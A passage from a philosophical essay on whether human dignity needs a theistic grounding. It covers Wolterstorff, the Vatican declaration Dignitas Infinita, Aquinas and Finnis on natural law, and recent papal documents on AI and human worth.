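Wollen asks why an all-powerful God could not do the same for an ape he calls Chunky by gradually improving her brain. If someone objects that she would then no longer be an ape, Wollen replies that she would still be Chunky. Jeff McMahan raised the same problem for those who base worth on potential, with his story of a dog whose brain grows until it can reason.

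Wolterstorff's answer also relies on human nature to explain why God would choose Tom and not the pig, although he had said that human nature gives someone like Tom very little worth. He could say that human nature only makes Tom *eligible* for the honour, as citizenship may make someone eligible for a medal without being an honour in itself. This is consistent, but then all of Tom's special worth has to come from the honour, and Redmond has put that part of the argument in doubt.

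Other theists extend God-given worth to animals. *Grounded in Love* (2016) uses Wolterstorff's idea of bestowed worth to defend animal rights, and argues that it supports them better than the secular theories of Martha Nussbaum and Tom Regan do.

### If there is no God

If Wolterstorff is right about secular accounts and there is no God, philosophers can explain why Ruth has rights, but nobody can explain why Ada and Tom do. An atheist might then stop believing that Ada and Tom have rights. Or she might keep the practice of human rights because it does good, as Wolterstorff thinks Richard Rorty did. Someone who is sure that Ada and Tom have rights might instead take the failure of secular accounts as a reason to believe in God.

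She could also conclude that Wolterstorff has overlooked an explanation. Most atheists are probably more confident that killing Ada would wrong her than that Wolterstorff has considered every possible explanation. They can keep the first belief without having an explanation of their own. Wolterstorff himself says that people can affirm everyone's dignity without being able to account for it.

He worries about whether a society can go on doing this for long, but says that he is not a prophet and does not know. In American experiments on human priority by Lucius Caviola and his colleagues, religious participants were no more likely than others to believe that humans have special worth, which is a small piece of evidence on the question. But Wolterstorff could answer that nonreligious Americans still live among the habits of a largely Christian culture.

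### What *Dignitas Infinita* says

The Vatican's Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith begins its declaration *Dignitas Infinita* (2024) by saying that every person has an infinite dignity, a principle "fully recognizable even by reason alone". It then gives three reasons from revelation for this dignity: God has imprinted his image on every person, became human in Jesus Christ, and calls everyone to share his life for ever.

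The declaration's philosophical argument uses an old definition of a person as an "individual substance of a rational nature". By this definition, an unborn child or an unconscious adult is a person even if she cannot reason. The declaration rejects the proposal to speak of "personal dignity" and reserve it for those who can reason, because this would exclude people with mental disabilities. It says the only condition for having human dignity is "membership in the human species".

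So the Church relies on human nature, which Wolterstorff refuses to do. Its view is close to that of Patrick Lee and Robert George, who think that every human being has a root capacity to reason. It is open to the same doubt about whether Tom has anything more than membership in a kind of being that can reason.

The declaration also describes the image of God differently from the theologians Wolterstorff criticises. It says that the image "does not define the soul or its intellectual abilities" but refers to the dignity of men and women, so Tom can bear it as fully as anyone. But if bearing God's image is the same as having this dignity, it cannot explain why people have it. God's love, which the declaration also mentions, would have to explain that, and this raises Wessling's dilemma again.

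The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith says that other creatures do not exist only for human use but have "a value of their own", though it reserves dignity for human beings. Reason might show that a pig has value and that people have more, but the Dicastery's declaration does not argue for the size of the difference, which would have to be enormous if human dignity is infinite. A review in Public Discourse of Charles Camosy's book *For Love of Animals* defends the view that the norms of justice hold only among human beings. Someone who accepts that view does not need to compare the two values, but Singer would ask why justice should hold only among humans.

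### The natural law theory behind it

The idea that reason can discover moral truths which God has also revealed comes largely from Thomas Aquinas, a thirteenth-century Italian friar. He held that all practical reasoning starts from one principle, that we should do and pursue good and avoid evil. The things human beings naturally incline towards, which reason recognises as good, give this principle its content. He thought that we tend to preserve our own existence, as everything does, that we have and raise young, as other animals do, and that as rational beings we also want to know the truth and live in society.

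Aquinas thought that everyone knows the most general moral principles and that almost anyone can see at once that murder and theft are wrong. Harder questions take wisdom, and people can go wrong even on easier ones. As an example, he cited Julius Caesar's report that the Germans saw nothing wrong with robbery. This is one reason he thought revelation was useful even for moral truths that reason can discover. It corrects mistakes that come from bad habits and strong feelings, and it reaches people who have no time for philosophy. People also learn from it about their final purpose, union with God, which Aquinas did not think they could work out for themselves.

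*Dignitas Infinita* makes a similar point by quoting Pope Benedict XVI, who blamed the slave trade on reason uncorrected by religion. The example is awkward because in 1452 Pope Nicholas V authorised the king of Portugal to enslave non-Christians. Benedict also said in the same speech that religion needs correction from reason. The view that each corrects the other is more plausible, but it means revelation cannot settle a dispute until people have used reason to decide how to interpret it.

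The Australian legal philosopher John Finnis gave the theory its best-known modern form in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). He accepts that no "ought" follows from an "is", so he starts from seven basic goods that he considers self-evident rather than from facts about human nature. These goods are life, knowledge, play, the experience of beauty, friendship, practical reasonableness and religion, which he defines as concern with the ultimate order of things, whatever it may be. He defends the good of knowledge by pointing out that someone who seriously argues that knowledge is not worth having seems to think that *this* truth is worth knowing.

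Finnis gets from these goods to rights by adding requirements for pursuing them reasonably. One forbids arbitrary preferences among persons, and another forbids ever choosing directly against a basic good. Since life is a basic good, nobody may intentionally kill an innocent person, whatever the benefits, and everyone has an absolute right not to be killed in this way.

### Whether anyone outside the tradition must agree

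Hardly anyone would deny that we should do good and avoid evil, but that is because the principle is close to what Henry Sidgwick called a sham-axiom. Singer and the Pope can both accept it. Finnis's goods say more, and many people with no religion would agree that knowledge and friendship are worth having for their own sake. Sidgwick would not, since he thought happiness was the only ultimate good, and it is difficult to show that he contradicted himself. (The argument about knowledge doesn't quite do it, because a person may argue for money, or for fun.)

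The rule against choosing directly against a basic good is much easier to reject. A utilitarian who would kill one person to save five can value life as highly as Finnis does, and he will say he is saving more of it. Finnis replies that basic goods cannot be measured against each other, so there is no total to maximise. But then it is unclear why five deaths are worse than one, as nearly everyone believes they are.

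Someone who accepts all this still needs to know *whose* goods count. Pigs are alive, play and keep company. They probably can't share in practical reasonableness or religion, but Tom may not be able to either. Finnis includes Tom because he is a human person, so Tom's protection under the theory depends on a claim about human nature that doesn't come from the list of goods.

In an essay in *Intractable Disputes about the Natural Law* (2009), Alasdair MacIntyre considers why people go on disagreeing about principles that everyone supposedly knows. *The Disintegration of the Idea of Human Rights* (Wright, 2010) reviews that book together with Wolterstorff's. MacIntyre argues that people who want to find the truth together must already follow certain rules, such as not lying to or threatening one another, and that these rules belong to the natural law. The argument is promising for anyone who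 wants to take part in such an inquiry, but weaker for someone who would rather win than learn. It is also not obvious how it protects a newborn, who cannot take part.

The Dicastery for the Doctrine of the Faith may use "reason alone" to mean reason without revelation, not that every reasoner has to accept human dignity. It quotes Pope Francis's view that reason can reach this conviction through reflection and dialogue, which can be true even if many intelligent people fail to reach it. W. D. Ross also used reason in this sense, and he admitted that he could not prove his principles to anyone who did not see them.

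The Church's history gives some grounds for caution. Aquinas thought a serious wrongdoer loses his human dignity, and that it can be good to kill him, as it can be good to kill an animal. *Dignitas Infinita* holds that no one can lose this dignity and that the death penalty violates it in all circumstances. It deals with part of the conflict by distinguishing the dignity people have just by existing from moral dignity, which they can lose by acting badly. But Aquinas had reason, scripture and the tradition to guide him, and still drew the opposite conclusion about executions. The declaration says the Church's understanding has grown. That may be so, since mathematicians also take centuries to prove some theorems, but they eventually produce a proof that other mathematicians can check.

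### Restatements in 2025 and 2026

The Vatican has repeated this teaching in two documents on artificial intelligence. *Antiqua et Nova*, a note from January 2025, warns against judging people by the work they can do and says that their worth comes from their creation in God's image, not from their skills or achievements. In May 2026 Pope Leo XIV presented his first encyclical, a formal letter on Church teaching, titled *Magnifica Humanitas*. USCCB's *In first encyclical, Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026) says Christianity's most original contribution to the discussion of AI is the conviction that a person is always more than what she has achieved, what her data reveal about her, or what a machine could imitate.

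Its reason is that human beings "are called to a fullness of life" in relationship and in giving themselves to others. This would apply to Ada and Tom whatever they can do, and it makes human worth independent of how clever machines or animals turn out to be. But an atheist does not believe that anyone has called human beings to this. If the conviction is an original contribution of Christian faith, she may also wonder how much of it people could have found by reason alone. A Catholic can answer that we recognise human dignity by reason and learn where it comes from through faith, but this does not give the atheist an argument from reason.
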